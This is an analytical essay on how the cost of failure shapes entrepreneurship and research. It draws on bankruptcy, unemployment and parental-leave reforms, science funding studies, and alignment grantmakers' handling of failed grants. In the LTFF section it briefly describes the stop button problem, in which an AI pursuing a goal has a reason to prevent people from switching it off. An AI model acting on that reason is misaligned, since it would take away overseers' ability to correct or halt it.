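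*Life After Death*, an experiment on American small firms, also suggests that attitudes matter less than one might expect. Owners commonly thought bankruptcy was embarrassing and would look bad to employees and customers. Short educational videos reduced this stigma for at least four months and made owners more interested in Chapter 11, a procedure that lets a company renegotiate its debts and keep operating, but the researchers found no long-term effect on what the firms did. The models would predict this if lenders' terms stayed the same. Bankruptcy lawyers and judges had a simpler explanation, which was that owners were overconfident about their companies and, to a lesser extent, overestimated legal fees.

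Law and self-sustaining stigma may also work together. Suppose that in the numerical example, old debts cost anyone who abandons a project £500,000. An able founder would then expect only £2.8 million from starting again, even on the better terms, and would carry on with the current project, so the experimental outcome would be impossible. Cancelling the debts would make it possible again but would not bring it about, because investors would still ask for half of the company and able founders would still carry on.

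A temporary subsidy could end self-sustaining stigma. If the government paid £600,000 to everyone who started again, an able founder would expect £3.1 million even on the worse terms, and so would abandon a mediocre project. Investors would soon notice that the founders starting again were abler than before, and would ask for a smaller share. Able founders would then keep abandoning mediocre projects even after the subsidy ended. No other explanation predicts this so clearly, so the best evidence for self-sustaining stigma would be a short-lived policy whose effects outlasted it. A permanent law that made failure less damaging would be a weaker test, because it should encourage founders whether or not stigma sustains itself.

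## Reforms that made failing cheaper in Japan, France and Canada

Three well-studied reforms in Japan, France and Canada reduced what founders lose if they fail. Because the reforms were permanent, studying them can't settle whether stigma sustains itself, but it can show whether the potential losses deter people from starting businesses, and what kind of people they deter.

The model by Lukyanov and colleagues implies that any newcomers will be less able than the existing founders. But some able people may stay in their jobs because they are cautious or have more to lose. If failing does these people less harm, the newcomers could be as able as the existing founders, or more so.

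Each reform reduced a different cost:

| | Japan | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Treatment of companies that can't pay their debts | Income while starting a business | The right to return to an old job |
| Who could benefit | Company founders and executives | Unemployed people starting a business | Employees having a baby |
| Before | The law aimed to punish poor managers and recover debts | Starting a business ended all claim to benefits | Employers kept the job open for 18 to 35 weeks |
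| After | Executives could keep their jobs and reorganise the company | Benefits topped up low earnings and resumed after a failure | Employers kept the job open for at least 52 weeks |
| Start | 2003 | July 2001 | Births from 31 December 2000 |

### Who founded companies in Japan

*Failure Is an Option*, by Robert Eberhart, Charles Eesley and Kathleen Eisenhardt, uses ten years of data on Japanese firms from before and after the bankruptcy reform. After the reform, bankruptcies and new firms both became more common, and new firms became more likely to grow fast.

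The researchers expected the reform to matter most to people with a lot to lose. They defined elite founders as graduates of Japan's top universities who were over 40, according to Stanford Technology Ventures Program's *Spurring Innovation by Bringing Down ‘Failure Barriers’*. Their rate of founding firms more than doubled. Other people also founded more firms, but the increase was smaller. Firms founded a year after the reform grew 44% faster than firms of a similar age founded before it.

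Elite founders also became more likely to declare bankruptcy. This could mean they were taking less care, but bankruptcy can also be a sensible choice. *Effects of the Bankruptcy Laws Reform on Banks* (2022) points out that managers who expect to keep their jobs have a reason to file before the company has lost much of its value. Easier bankruptcy may also lead able founders to give up marginal companies and start better ones, as Landier's model would predict. We can't tell which of these happened from the number of bankruptcies alone.

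The main doubt about the Japanese results is that the law changed for the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected founders to compare with. The researchers compared elite founders with others, but anything else that encouraged educated people in middle age to start companies around 2003 would produce the same pattern. For example, Japan had also made it easier for young companies to list on the stock market, though that reform probably doesn't explain the faster growth, because Eberhart, Eisenhardt and Eesley (2013), in *How Making it Easier to Succeed Reduces Success*, found that the ventures that followed it performed worse.

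The date of the reform is also somewhat unclear. Xu's *Bankruptcy Resolution in Japan* describes an earlier change in April 2000, when the Civil Rehabilitation Law introduced a quicker procedure for bankrupt firms. When Eberhart and his co-authors tested 2000, 2001 and 2002 as false reform dates, the extra rise in foundings by elite graduates disappeared, which supports 2003 as the turning point. The extra growth of elite founders' firms became smaller but did not disappear, which is hard to interpret because the years after a false date include the years after the real one.

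Founders may also have gained less in practice than the law provided. Xu found that most bankrupt firms still replaced their senior managers at an abnormal rate, whichever procedure they used. *Effects of the Bankruptcy Laws Reform on Banks* warns that lenders who expect to recover less from a bankrupt company may lend less. The elite share of founders could then rise because people without savings or connections could no longer borrow. But people outside the elite also founded more companies, which suggests that any such effect did not outweigh the encouragement.

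### French founders who kept their benefits

Before the French reform, an unemployed person who started a business gave up any remaining unemployment benefits, even if the business soon failed. *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) studies what happened when this rule ended. The unemployment agency began topping up founders' earnings to the level of their benefits. Founders whose businesses failed could claim their remaining benefits for up to three years.

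Suppose a cook who receives €1,000 a month in benefits could start a catering business with an even chance of earning €1,500 a month or nothing. Under the old rule she would get €750 on average, so she was better off on benefits. Under the new rule she would get €1,500 if the business worked and €1,000 if it didn't, or €1,250 on average. The reform helps only people who are unsure how well they will do. A cook certain to earn €1,500 would gain nothing from it, and one certain to earn only €400 would have no financial reason to start, because she would receive €1,000 either way.

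Unemployed founders tend to start small businesses without forming a separate legal company. Hombert and colleagues therefore ranked 290 industries by how common such businesses had been among new firms before the reform. They compared the quarter of industries where these businesses had been most common, which included taxi driving and personal services, with the quarter where they had been least common, which included property development and film production. After the reform, the number of new firms rose by 12 to 14 percentage points more in the first group.

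The timing makes this result less certain. The reform took effect in July 2001, but an intensive publicity campaign began only in September 2002, and the French economy slowed sharply in 2002. If the slowdown mainly discouraged founders in the less exposed industries, it would explain the difference instead of the reform. However, the gap kept widening for several years, and total sales did not rise significantly faster in the more exposed industries.

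Hombert and colleagues also estimated how many firms unemployed people started, using the number of claims for a separate subsidy for unemployed founders that the reform had left unchanged. Their estimate rose from about 5,700 firms a month in 2002 to 9,000 in 2006, an increase almost as large as the rise in new firms of all kinds. New firms also increased most in industries where the share of founders claiming the subsidy had grown. Growth in the share of unemployed founders who did not claim it was not linked to a larger increase. Those founders had probably not heard of the reform either.

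In Hombert and colleagues' model, the reform could have affected quality in two ways. If people vary widely in their ability to run a business, cheaper failure should attract only a few extra founders, who should be much worse than the rest. If people are more alike, it should attract many extra founders who are nearly as good. France seems closer to the second case. Many more people started businesses, and compared with new firms in less exposed industries, those in the exposed industries did not become more likely to close within two years or significantly less likely to hire.

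But it is hard to judge the extra firms from these averages, because most founders would have started anyway. If the reform increased the number of new firms by 14%, then only 14 in every 114 existed because of it. In the most exposed industries, the share of new firms that hired someone within two years fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed. If the extra firms caused the whole fall, they were about 7 points less likely to hire than the others. With the usual margin of error, the gap could be as large as 17 points, which is a lot when only about a quarter of new firms hired anyone. The reform could therefore have attracted many people whose businesses never grew.

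The evidence on survival is stronger. By the same calculation, about 10% of the extra firms closed within two years, compared with 17% of the others. Even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error, the extra firms were only about 5 percentage points more likely to close than the others.

Surveys also found no decline in founders' education or in their plans to hire. But the survey meant to cover the post-reform period ran in the first half of 2002, before the publicity campaign, so few of the founders in it can have started businesses because of the new rules.

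Hombert and colleagues estimate that the extra firms created between 9,000 and 24,000 jobs a year, but small existing firms in the same industries lost about 8,000. New firms produced about €7,000 more per worker each year than the shrinking existing firms. So the reform may have raised the economy's productivity even if it did little for total employment.

### A guaranteed way back in Canada

Sweden requires employers to give workers up to six months' leave to try starting a business. Canada's reform was meant to give new parents more time at home, but an employee on leave can also work on a business idea, knowing that she can return to her old job.

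Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2016), in *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, use the reform to test whether people avoid starting businesses because they fear they won't find as good a job if the business fails. Only mothers who gave birth on or after 31 December 2000 could take the longer leave. The provinces announced the change in November at the earliest, long after these women had become pregnant. Births did not jump significantly at the cutoff, so few women seem to have delayed a birth to qualify.

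Gottlieb and colleagues looked at parents whose first child was born within 60 days of the cutoff. To remove the effects of the economy and the turn of the year, they subtracted any change among fathers, few of whom took leave before or after the reform. The longer leave raised the share of mothers who were self-employed five years later by 1.9 percentage points. Since 4.2% of the mothers in the sample were self-employed, this is an increase of about 45%, with a margin of error from 11% to 80%. The effect was larger in provinces that had lengthened leave the most, and it did not appear around the same date in other years.

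If fear for their careers had been holding these women back, the reform should have had the most effect where leaving a job is most costly. Gottlieb and colleagues used tax records to estimate how much pay people in each industry lost by leaving for self-employment and later returning. The effect was concentrated among mothers who had worked in industries with the largest losses. The new businesses also tended to be in industries where starting up is cheap or failure is common. Trying out a business before committing to it is most useful in those industries.

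One founder, whom the researchers quote from a newspaper, used her leave to start finding clients and called the leave her "security blanket". A woman in her position could run the kind of preliminary test Kerr and colleagues describe, and go back to work if it went badly. But census and tax records don't show how most of the mothers spent their leave. Some may have had no business in mind and found that they no longer wanted to work for an employer. If that were common, the longer leave should also have led more of the mothers who remained employees to change industry or move house, but it didn't.

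A more serious doubt is that the reform also gave mothers more money. The government paid parents on leave 55% of their earnings, up to C$413 a week, and the reform extended these payments from 25 weeks to 50. Quebec offers a partial check, because employers there already had to keep jobs open for 70 weeks and only the payments changed. Gottlieb and colleagues found no significant effect on self-employment in Quebec. This suggests that the money alone was not enough to raise self-employment, but a guaranteed job might not have been enough without the money either.

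The businesses the reform encouraged were often substantial. More mothers ran incorporated businesses and businesses with paid employees, while the number running unincorporated businesses or those without employees did not increase significantly. An earlier draft, *Experimenting with Entrepreneurship*, attributes the results to better-educated founders.

However, the census counted only businesses still operating in 2006, by which time many of the weakest would have closed. The tax records, which cover earlier years, show the effect growing until 2003 and then shrinking somewhat, presumably because some businesses had failed. In most comparisons, the effect on stronger businesses was not significantly larger than on weaker ones. The reform therefore produced some solid businesses but may also have produced weak ones.

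### Could cheaper failure make founders careless?

These reforms could make founders less careful even if they don't attract less able people. The French rules weaken the incentive to earn more while on benefits. If the cook raises her business's monthly earnings from €400 to €800, her total income that month stays at €1,000 because the agency reduces her benefits by €400. She can claim the unpaid benefits later if she still needs them. If many founders had stopped trying for this reason, more of their businesses should have closed. The French figures show no sign of that, although neither they nor the Canadian figures measure effort directly.

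These founders still had good reasons to succeed. French founders who failed received no more than they could have by staying unemployed, and Canadian mothers on leave lived on little more than half their pay, or less if their salaries had been high. A scheme that made failing more comfortable than an ordinary job might attract very different people.

The French and Canadian results also concern people deciding whether to leave unemployment or a job to start a business, and most of them were probably not starting again after a failure. Gottschalk and Müller found that founders in Germany who had already failed did worse than newcomers. So protecting founders on their first attempt could work well even if encouraging every failed founder to try again would not.

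### Material costs and attitudes

More people started businesses when it became less risky, though none of the three reforms required anyone to think better of people who fail. The French and Canadian studies compare people who lived in the same country at the same time, so national differences in culture can't explain their results. A government that wants more founders therefore doesn't have to wait for attitudes to change.

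Attitudes can still stop people from using their legal rights. Canadian parents could divide 35 of the 52 weeks of leave between them as they wished, but very few fathers took any of those weeks. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that fathers avoid taking leave because they worry about how employers and coworkers will react. Founders who think using a bankruptcy procedure is shameful might likewise avoid one that would save their company.

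A low opinion of failed founders can also lead employers to offer them worse jobs. Canada's job guarantee protected mothers from this even if their employers thought no better of failed founders than before. That may be why the reform had the most effect in industries where returning founders lost the most pay, although some of that loss could reflect outdated skills. A research organisation could also offer such a guarantee.

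The effects of law and attitude are harder to separate in Japan. Replacing a law meant to punish managers may have persuaded people that failure was becoming more acceptable, and Eberhart attributes the results to "regulations and beliefs" together. Japan may also have softened its law partly because influential people had already become more tolerant of failure. Countries with risk-averse cultures are more likely to have laws that make failure expensive, according to strategy+business's summary of a study of bankruptcy laws around the world.

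However, the Japanese public as a whole did not become eager to start companies. In the European Commission's 2012 survey, nine years after the reform, people in Japan were much less interested in doing so than Americans or Germans were.

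## Scientists funded with room to fail

Research funders also decide how heavily to penalize failure. They can stop paying when early results disappoint, or they can forgive a bad start and wait longer. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared American life scientists under these two arrangements. Some held appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that supports selected scientists at their own universities. The others depended on project grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency and the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

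| | Howard Hughes appointment | NIH project grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the money supports | A person, who can change projects | A project described in advance |
| Length | Five years, usually renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| First review | Fairly lenient | As strict as any other |
| Feedback | Detailed, from leading scientists | Limited |
| If the funder does not renew | Money tapers off over two years | Money stops |

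A biologist whose main idea fails in the second year of an NIH grant has little time to find another before she must apply for renewal, and the reviewers will compare her results with what she proposed. With a Howard Hughes appointment, she could drop the idea, spend three years on a different one and still have a good chance of renewal. But the appointment isn't permanent, so she would eventually have to produce something important.

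### More hits and more flops

Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed in the 1990s. The institute picks people who are already doing very well, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would have been unfair. The control group was 393 scientists who had won prizes for promising young researchers from one of five foundations and later relied on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier careers most resembled those of the Howard Hughes investigators, then compared how much each group's output changed after the date of the appointment.

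The appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that, allowing for their age, were cited less than anything the investigators had written before their appointment. Their subjects also changed, with keywords that were newer to the field and overlapped less with those on their earlier papers.

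Azoulay and colleagues see the flops as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks. If the institute had just picked people who were about to become stars, we would expect more hits but not more flops. But the flops rose by about as much as the total number of papers, so an investigator's typical paper was no more likely to flop than before, and publishing more of everything could explain the increase. The change in keywords is better evidence that the investigators were trying new things.

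These results should appeal to a funder that depends on a few large successes, since the number of top papers nearly doubled while the number of flops rose by about a third. But the lenient terms may not have caused the improvement. The institute's judges may have known about promising unpublished work, and universities had a reason to nominate people just before a big discovery. The appointment also brings prestige and substantial money, which would help a scientist even if the reviews were strict.

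### Why leniency is not enough

The idea that a lenient start encourages new work comes from a model by Manso, one of the three researchers. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) considers a funder who pays someone to work for two periods and sees only whether each period ends in success or failure. The worker can repeat a method known to work fairly well (exploitation), try a new one that will probably do worse at first (exploration), or do very little.

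Suppose the known method succeeds half the time, while the new method has a 40% chance of always succeeding and a 60% chance of always failing. A worker who repeats the known method averages one success over the two periods. A worker who tries the new method first, and goes back to the known one if it fails, averages 1.1. Exploration is better for the funder, even though the first attempt is more likely to fail.

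A funder who renews only after an early success will discourage it. The known method gives the worker a 50% chance of renewal and the new one only 40%, so someone who mainly wants to stay funded will choose the known method. Forgiving every failure creates a different problem, which becomes clear if we add a worker who does very little and succeeds 10% of the time:

| Results | Does very little | Repeats the known method | Tries the new method first |
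|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 1% | 25% | 40% |
| Success, then failure | 9% | 25% | 0% |
| Failure, then success | 9% | 25% | 30% |
| Two failures | 81% | 25% | 30% |

Someone who fails twice may have explored, but has more likely done very little. Two successes are the best evidence of exploration. With these numbers, Manso's cheapest effective contract pays the most for two successes, less for a failure followed by a success, and nothing for the other two outcomes. A worker who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

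In some cases, it is worth paying for failure itself. If the known method worked 80% of the time and the new one had a 70% chance of being sound, someone who tried the new method would be one and a half times as likely to fail early as someone who used the known one, but only slightly more likely to succeed twice (70% compared with 64%). Early failure would then be the clearer sign that the worker had tried something new, and if the new method also took noticeably more effort, the best contract would pay for early failure. The funder would also have to offer a larger reward for lasting success, because otherwise people could collect the payment by doing nothing.

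The funder must also commit to the whole arrangement in advance. If it can only promise to pay for the current period, rewarding success pushes people towards the known method, and rewarding failure pays them to be idle. When the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will persuade anyone to try it. Exploring is also only worthwhile if people get feedback soon enough to decide whether to continue.

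Manso is less definite about dismissing people after a failure. The threat of dismissal makes it riskier to do nothing, but also riskier to explore. Whether a funder should use it depends on which is the bigger danger, idleness or excessive caution.

The Howard Hughes terms are close to the terms that work best in the model. The institute is lenient at the first review, funds scientists over a long period, gives them detailed feedback, and keeps supporting those who do well in the end. An arrangement that copied only the lenient first review would leave out the continued support, which gives scientists a reason to succeed.

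The model assumes that everyone is equally able, so its funder never uses results to find out who is good. This omission matters a lot in practice, because real funders do use results that way, and forgiving early failures means keeping some people who will never succeed. The earlier arithmetic on long shots and safe projects suggests that this leniency does less harm when the projects are long shots.

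### A test with lemonade stands

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory in a laboratory by randomly assigning people to pay schemes. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing from more than six million combinations of location, price, colour, sugar content and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling strong green lemonade at a high price in the business district, but admitted never having tried anywhere else.

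The advice was sound, but selling in the school district could be more profitable. To do well there, participants had to change several other things as well, such as making the lemonade sweeter and cheaper. Anyone who moved the stand was therefore likely to lose money for a few rounds. These are the shares of participants who had moved it to the school by the last round:

| Pay scheme | Participants | At the school in the last round |
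|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage for each round | 51 | 60% |
| Half of the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends early if profits are low in the first ten | 71 | 45% |
| The same, with a payment if the game ends early | 78 | 65% |

Paying participants for profits from the start worked worst. They mostly adjusted the previous manager's recipe, and the most risk-averse among them were the least likely to find the best strategy. People on a fixed wage lost nothing by experimenting, but many did it carelessly. Only 55% kept a careful record of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds.

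The lenient third scheme produced better results for less money than the fixed wage. Its participants' best rounds earned an average profit of 145 francs, the game's currency, so half the profit from ten such rounds would have been 725 francs, or $7.25. People on the fixed wage received $10. More generous pay therefore doesn't explain the better results here, whereas money is one of the things that make the Howard Hughes comparison hard to interpret.

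The threat of ending the game early removed most of the benefit. Participants had to earn 800 francs in the first ten rounds, which they could do by following the manager's advice. Ederer and Manso point out that a target nobody could reach without exploring would have had a different effect. A payment of 250 francs to those who missed the target restored much of the willingness to explore. The difference between 45% and 65% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two years of tapering support from Howard Hughes play a similar role to the 250-franc payment.

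Random assignment rules out selection effects, but the experiment lasted only about an hour, and the researchers had made sure there was something better to find. A scientist might explore for ten years and find nothing. Players could also tell within ten rounds whether a new location was working, whereas a funder may not know after five years whether a research idea is sound.

### Setbacks early in a career

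The Howard Hughes investigators were already leading scientists when the institute appointed them, and the scientists in the control group had won prizes. Both groups had shown that they could do excellent work and would do it without close supervision. A funder offering the same freedom to someone straight out of graduate school has much less evidence of either, and may waste more money on people who lose focus. So we can't infer from the results what would happen if a funder were equally lenient with unproven researchers.

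*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) provides some evidence on less established scientists. It compares 623 people who just missed an NIH grant with 561 who just won one. All had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years, and their proposals had scored very close to the cutoff for a grant worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. The two groups were alike on all 11 characteristics the researchers checked, including past publications and the reputation of their universities.

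Narrowly missing a grant drove some scientists out of the NIH system. A year later, the share still active was 11 percentage points lower among those who had missed than among those who had won. The researchers' stricter estimate is that one near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the system for good over the next ten years. The study counted people as active only if they later applied for or received NIH money, so some of those often described as having left science may have continued their research in industry or abroad.

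Winning a first grant doesn't guarantee that a scientist will stay funded either. In *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, Haggerty and Fenton (2018) followed 1,496 scientists who had won their first major grant from one of the NIH's institutes. By 2016, 43% had failed to win another.

Those who stayed after a near miss did better than the narrow winners. They published about as many papers, but in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners. They did so despite receiving an average of $290,000 less from the NIH over those years. Their papers were also more likely to report a clinical trial or be cited by one.

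The near misses still came out ahead after Wang and colleagues allowed for the possibility that weaker scientists had given up. They removed narrow winners until the same share of each group remained, choosing those who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, which raised the winners' average as far as it reasonably could. The researchers conclude that the setback made people better, perhaps because they worked harder or learned something from it. They found no explanation in changes of topic, university or collaborators.

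I would treat that conclusion with some caution. The main comparison counts papers rather than people, and because one scientist's papers tend to resemble each other, this makes the difference look more certain than it is. The estimates that adjust for applicants' scores are only just statistically significant.

Even if the improvement is real, it may only make up for the people who left. Suppose 80 of every 100 narrow winners and 68 of every 100 near misses remain active, and each publishes 20 papers. At the hit rates above, the winners would produce about 213 highly cited papers and the near misses about 219. The setback would have helped those who stayed but barely changed the group's total output, and 12 more people in every 100 would have lost the career they wanted. Wang and colleagues say that funders should not put obstacles in the way of young scientists.

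These setbacks also differ from a failed research bet. The applicants had proposed a project and been turned down, often by a tiny margin, so the rejection was almost no evidence about their ability, and a funder would have been wrong to hold it against them later. The study doesn't show how much a funder should hold against someone who won the grant and whose project then failed.

### The cost of moving to a new subject

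Ambitious projects often require people to work on something unfamiliar. *Adaptability and the pivot penalty in science and technology* (Hill and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measured what usually happens when they do. For millions of papers, it compared the journals each paper cited with those its authors had cited in their recent work. The less the two sets overlapped, the larger the change of direction, or pivot.

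Papers that stayed closest to their authors' earlier work had a 7.4% chance of being among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 2.2% for papers that moved furthest away. Patents showed a similar pattern, and the penalty for moving away has grown over the past five decades.

Scientists may be more likely to change direction when their research is going badly, which could produce the penalty even if changing direction does no harm. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that pushed scientists to change direction. When a journal withdrew a paper that other scientists had been building on, those scientists moved further from their usual subjects and their later work had less impact. The Covid-19 pandemic drew many researchers into a new subject. Papers about it attracted a lot of attention, but the researchers who had moved furthest from their usual subjects benefited less.

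An anonymous reviewer for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting deserved more attention (Evaluator 1, 2025, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*). The reviewer also questioned measuring the distance of a pivot by journals instead of fields, and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty. That is plausible, since a paper that opens up a new subject may come years before anyone else works on it. Citations also measure what other scientists found useful, and a neglected subject has few scientists to cite work on it.

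*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* supports the basic finding, reporting that a researcher's papers received about a quarter more citations in periods when their work was substantially more specialised. The benefit was smaller later in researchers' careers, so young researchers may lose the most by working on many topics.

People at the very start of their careers might still lose little by changing subjects, since they have no reputation or professional network to leave behind. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using all 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. More than a third of the applicants wanted to change subjects.

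An average-sized change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%, after adjusting for grades, test scores and other differences. This effect is small, about the same as that of a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. It seemed even smaller for applicants with a recommendation from somebody in the new field, although on the main measure that difference could be due to chance.

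The larger disadvantage came after admission, when students who had made an average-sized change were about 11% less likely to graduate at any given time than those who had not changed. They published about as much as the others and received about as many citations, and they were no more likely to be among the top fifth of their year. Xiang and colleagues therefore found no sign that moving early offered a small chance of a large reward. But the study measured only early publications, and the benefit of combining two fields might take longer to appear.

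All this seems to conflict with the Howard Hughes results, where scientists changed direction and produced more hits. Part of the explanation may be that they didn't move far from what they knew, since a scientist can ask a new question with familiar tools and her papers would still have newer keywords. The Howard Hughes investigators also had years to learn a new subject and enough money to hire people who already understood it, while most scientists who change direction have neither. And the institute had chosen people who might have succeeded at almost anything.

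If changing subjects lowers the odds of success at first, researchers who moved a long way should be compared with others who moved as far. Comparing them with specialists who stayed put would make them look worse than they are. In the *Nature* study, 98% of papers written after such a move were unremarkable, so a researcher who moved that far and produced nothing remarkable had a typical result. Evaluators should also wait longer before judging, since the doctoral students who changed subjects took longer to finish.

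## How alignment funders and employers treat work that did not pay off

Nobody seems to have run a résumé experiment on alignment jobs, or followed the careers of alignment researchers whose projects failed. The evidence is limited to funders' policies, public arguments over particular grants, and announcements by research teams that changed direction. These sources show fairly well how people in the field think about failure, but they show much less about what happens to researchers whose projects fail.

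### Funders that expect failures

The managers of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund will fund work that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. They compare themselves to venture capitalists in *Our grantmaking process*. They also value what a grant can teach them. Their team was the first to fund Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted that such videos were worth funding. They made the grant partly to find out whether the videos were worthwhile, and now consider it one of their best.

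The fund's published criteria mention applicants' past successes but not their past failures. People new to AI safety can still get money if there are other signs that they will do good work.

One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and then other managers add their scores. The fund approves a grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. This method can work against unusual ideas. Suppose two of five managers think a strange proposal could transform the field and score it 5, while the other three see no value in it and score it 0. The average is 2, so the fund rejects it, but a proposal that all five think is fairly good and score 3 could pass. Because the scale stops at 5, a manager also can't show that one project is worth ten ordinary good ones. Long shots can still be funded, but mainly when most of the managers believe in them.

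Venture investors can lose no more than their stake, but an alignment grant can do harm. ARM Fund tries to screen out work that might make dangerous systems look safe, or that might speed up AI progress and so leave less time to reduce the risks. If a project does harm that its leaders could have foreseen, a funder has good reason to hold that harm against them, however unlikely the project was to succeed.

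### A $100,000 video game

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term prospects, gave $100,000 to Lone Pine Games. The company planned a video game about the stop button problem, which is that an AI system pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. The company seems to have produced very little. A critic later pointed out that Rob Miles had already explained the problem clearly in videos from 2017, and that donors expected the fund to analyse its grants rigorously.

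The grant's evaluator replied that most early-stage software projects fail, and that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a competent engineer's time at market rates. The evaluator agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said they probably would not make it again, partly because funding conditions had changed. In mid-2022 funders had plenty of money, some of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and had trouble finding good projects.

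Another participant in the debate objected that although nobody can predict whether a game will change people's minds, a funder should usually be able to predict whether the game will exist. Similarly, a researcher who runs the planned experiments and gets a disappointing answer has failed at a long shot. Never running them counts much more against the researcher, because most able people manage that step, so the failure is closer to failing at a safe project. The evaluator might answer that in software, even finishing a product is a long shot.

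The fund did not try to recover the money. One of its managers believed the company had worked the hours it promised, and would have been much more inclined to ask for the money back if it had not. Grantees had to report progress every six months, but the manager was reluctant to penalise poor progress when the two sides had never agreed what good progress would be. Linking payments to specific results might have helped, but it could have doubled the time needed to assess an application, and the fund's average grant was only about $40,000.

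The LTFF judged the company by its effort and honesty, which is how a funder should treat an honest failure. But effort is hard for a funder to observe, and in Manso's model, a funder that forgives every failure ends up paying some people to do very little. A progress report every six months is a weak safeguard against that.

### When many failures add up

Some people defended the grant as hits-based grantmaking. Others replied that this approach only works if some grants are hits, and that nobody had checked whether any were. One critic had found in 2022 that EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, had received about $50 million and made hundreds of grants without publishing any assessment of the results. Somebody else pointed to an outside evaluation that covered only about two dozen grants. A fund manager agreed that there should be more evaluations. The fund had commissioned some and been unhappy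 with them.

Large successes can also be hard to recognise. *Universal Paperclips*, one of the most popular games ever made about AI safety, casts the player as an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. In a debate about its effect, one participant knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it, and concluded that such games probably achieve little. Another knew several people who had first met ideas about AI safety through the game, and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000.

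A funder can forgive everyone it has supported and still stop funding that kind of project. Suppose it thinks the success rate for grants to unknown young researchers is equally likely to be one in 50 or one in 500, where success means producing an important result. A single failure barely changes its view, but after 50 failures in a row, it should think there is only a 29% chance that the rate is one in 50.

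A researcher who had benefited from early-career grants made a similar argument in another forum discussion, saying that funders had made many such grants without getting any field-changing research, and that this was a small but real reason to raise the bar. Someone replied that funders had never tried the idea properly. They said a proper attempt would last at least two years and demand few results along the way. Experienced researchers would decide whether to continue it based on how the person's thinking was developing, and would value a good criticism of existing ideas as much as a new one. If the earlier grants were too short or too cautious to work, their failure is weak evidence about longer ones.

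### Judging a programme by its successes

Manifund, a charity that lets donors fund projects through its website, gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to distribute as they see fit. It calls their grants "regrants". *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) reviewed three that Manifund was especially pleased with and three it considered a poor fit for the programme.

| Project | Amount | Richardson's view |
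|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, research on how structure forms in neural networks during training | $143,200 | Good: its first funding, so work began months earlier |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $37,000 | Good: other donors were nervous about the subject |
| The 2024 edition of a survey of AI safety research | $9,000 | Good: quick, and attracted other donors |
| A new AI benchmark by Epoch AI | $200,000 | Poor fit: confidential, and might speed up AI progress |
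| AI Frontiers, a site for articles on AI safety | $250,000 | Poor fit: the expert gave the money to his own organisation's project |
| SaferAI, an AI policy organisation | $100,000 | Poor fit: possibly growing too fast |

None of the six had failed. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, added that the three poor fits were not necessarily bad grants and that some of the recipients deserved much more money. Epoch AI has since received a $68 million renewal from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety.

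The Timaeus grant shows how a funder can prepare for disappointment. According to Richardson, it was meant to find out whether a new research agenda was worth pursuing, not to produce major results straight away, so a clear "no" would also have been a success. But the answer was yes, so we don't know whether Manifund would have been as pleased with a no. The survey of AI safety research is a slightly better test, because it attracted about half as much approval on the forum LessWrong as the previous edition, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared. Richardson would still have supported the grant knowing this in advance.

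A year later, the programme's organisers argued in Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) that a few successes can prove the value of giving, because giving is hits-based. Their best example was again Timaeus, which had merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), they calculated what Manifund's early support would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. They credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, about 53 times the $599,700 it had raised in 2023. At that rate, Manifund's $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the programme's entire $5.2 million budget to date.

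This calculation leaves out dilution. Each time a startup sells new shares, the earlier investors own a smaller share of it. Timaeus raised money again in 2024 and 2025 and then shared in the Resolution grant. If new investors had bought a fifth of the company each time, Manifund's stake would be worth about $3.9 million, less than the programme's budget. But about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, and crediting Timaeus with half of the grant would raise the figure to almost $10 million.

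The more serious problem is that the calculation counts money raised, not progress on alignment. A startup's investors eventually sell their shares for a profit or lose their money. Resolution's grant shows another funder thought highly of the team, but the new organisation has had little time to produce results. If funders judge their grants by whether other funders follow, an agenda can look successful for years without anyone learning whether it works.

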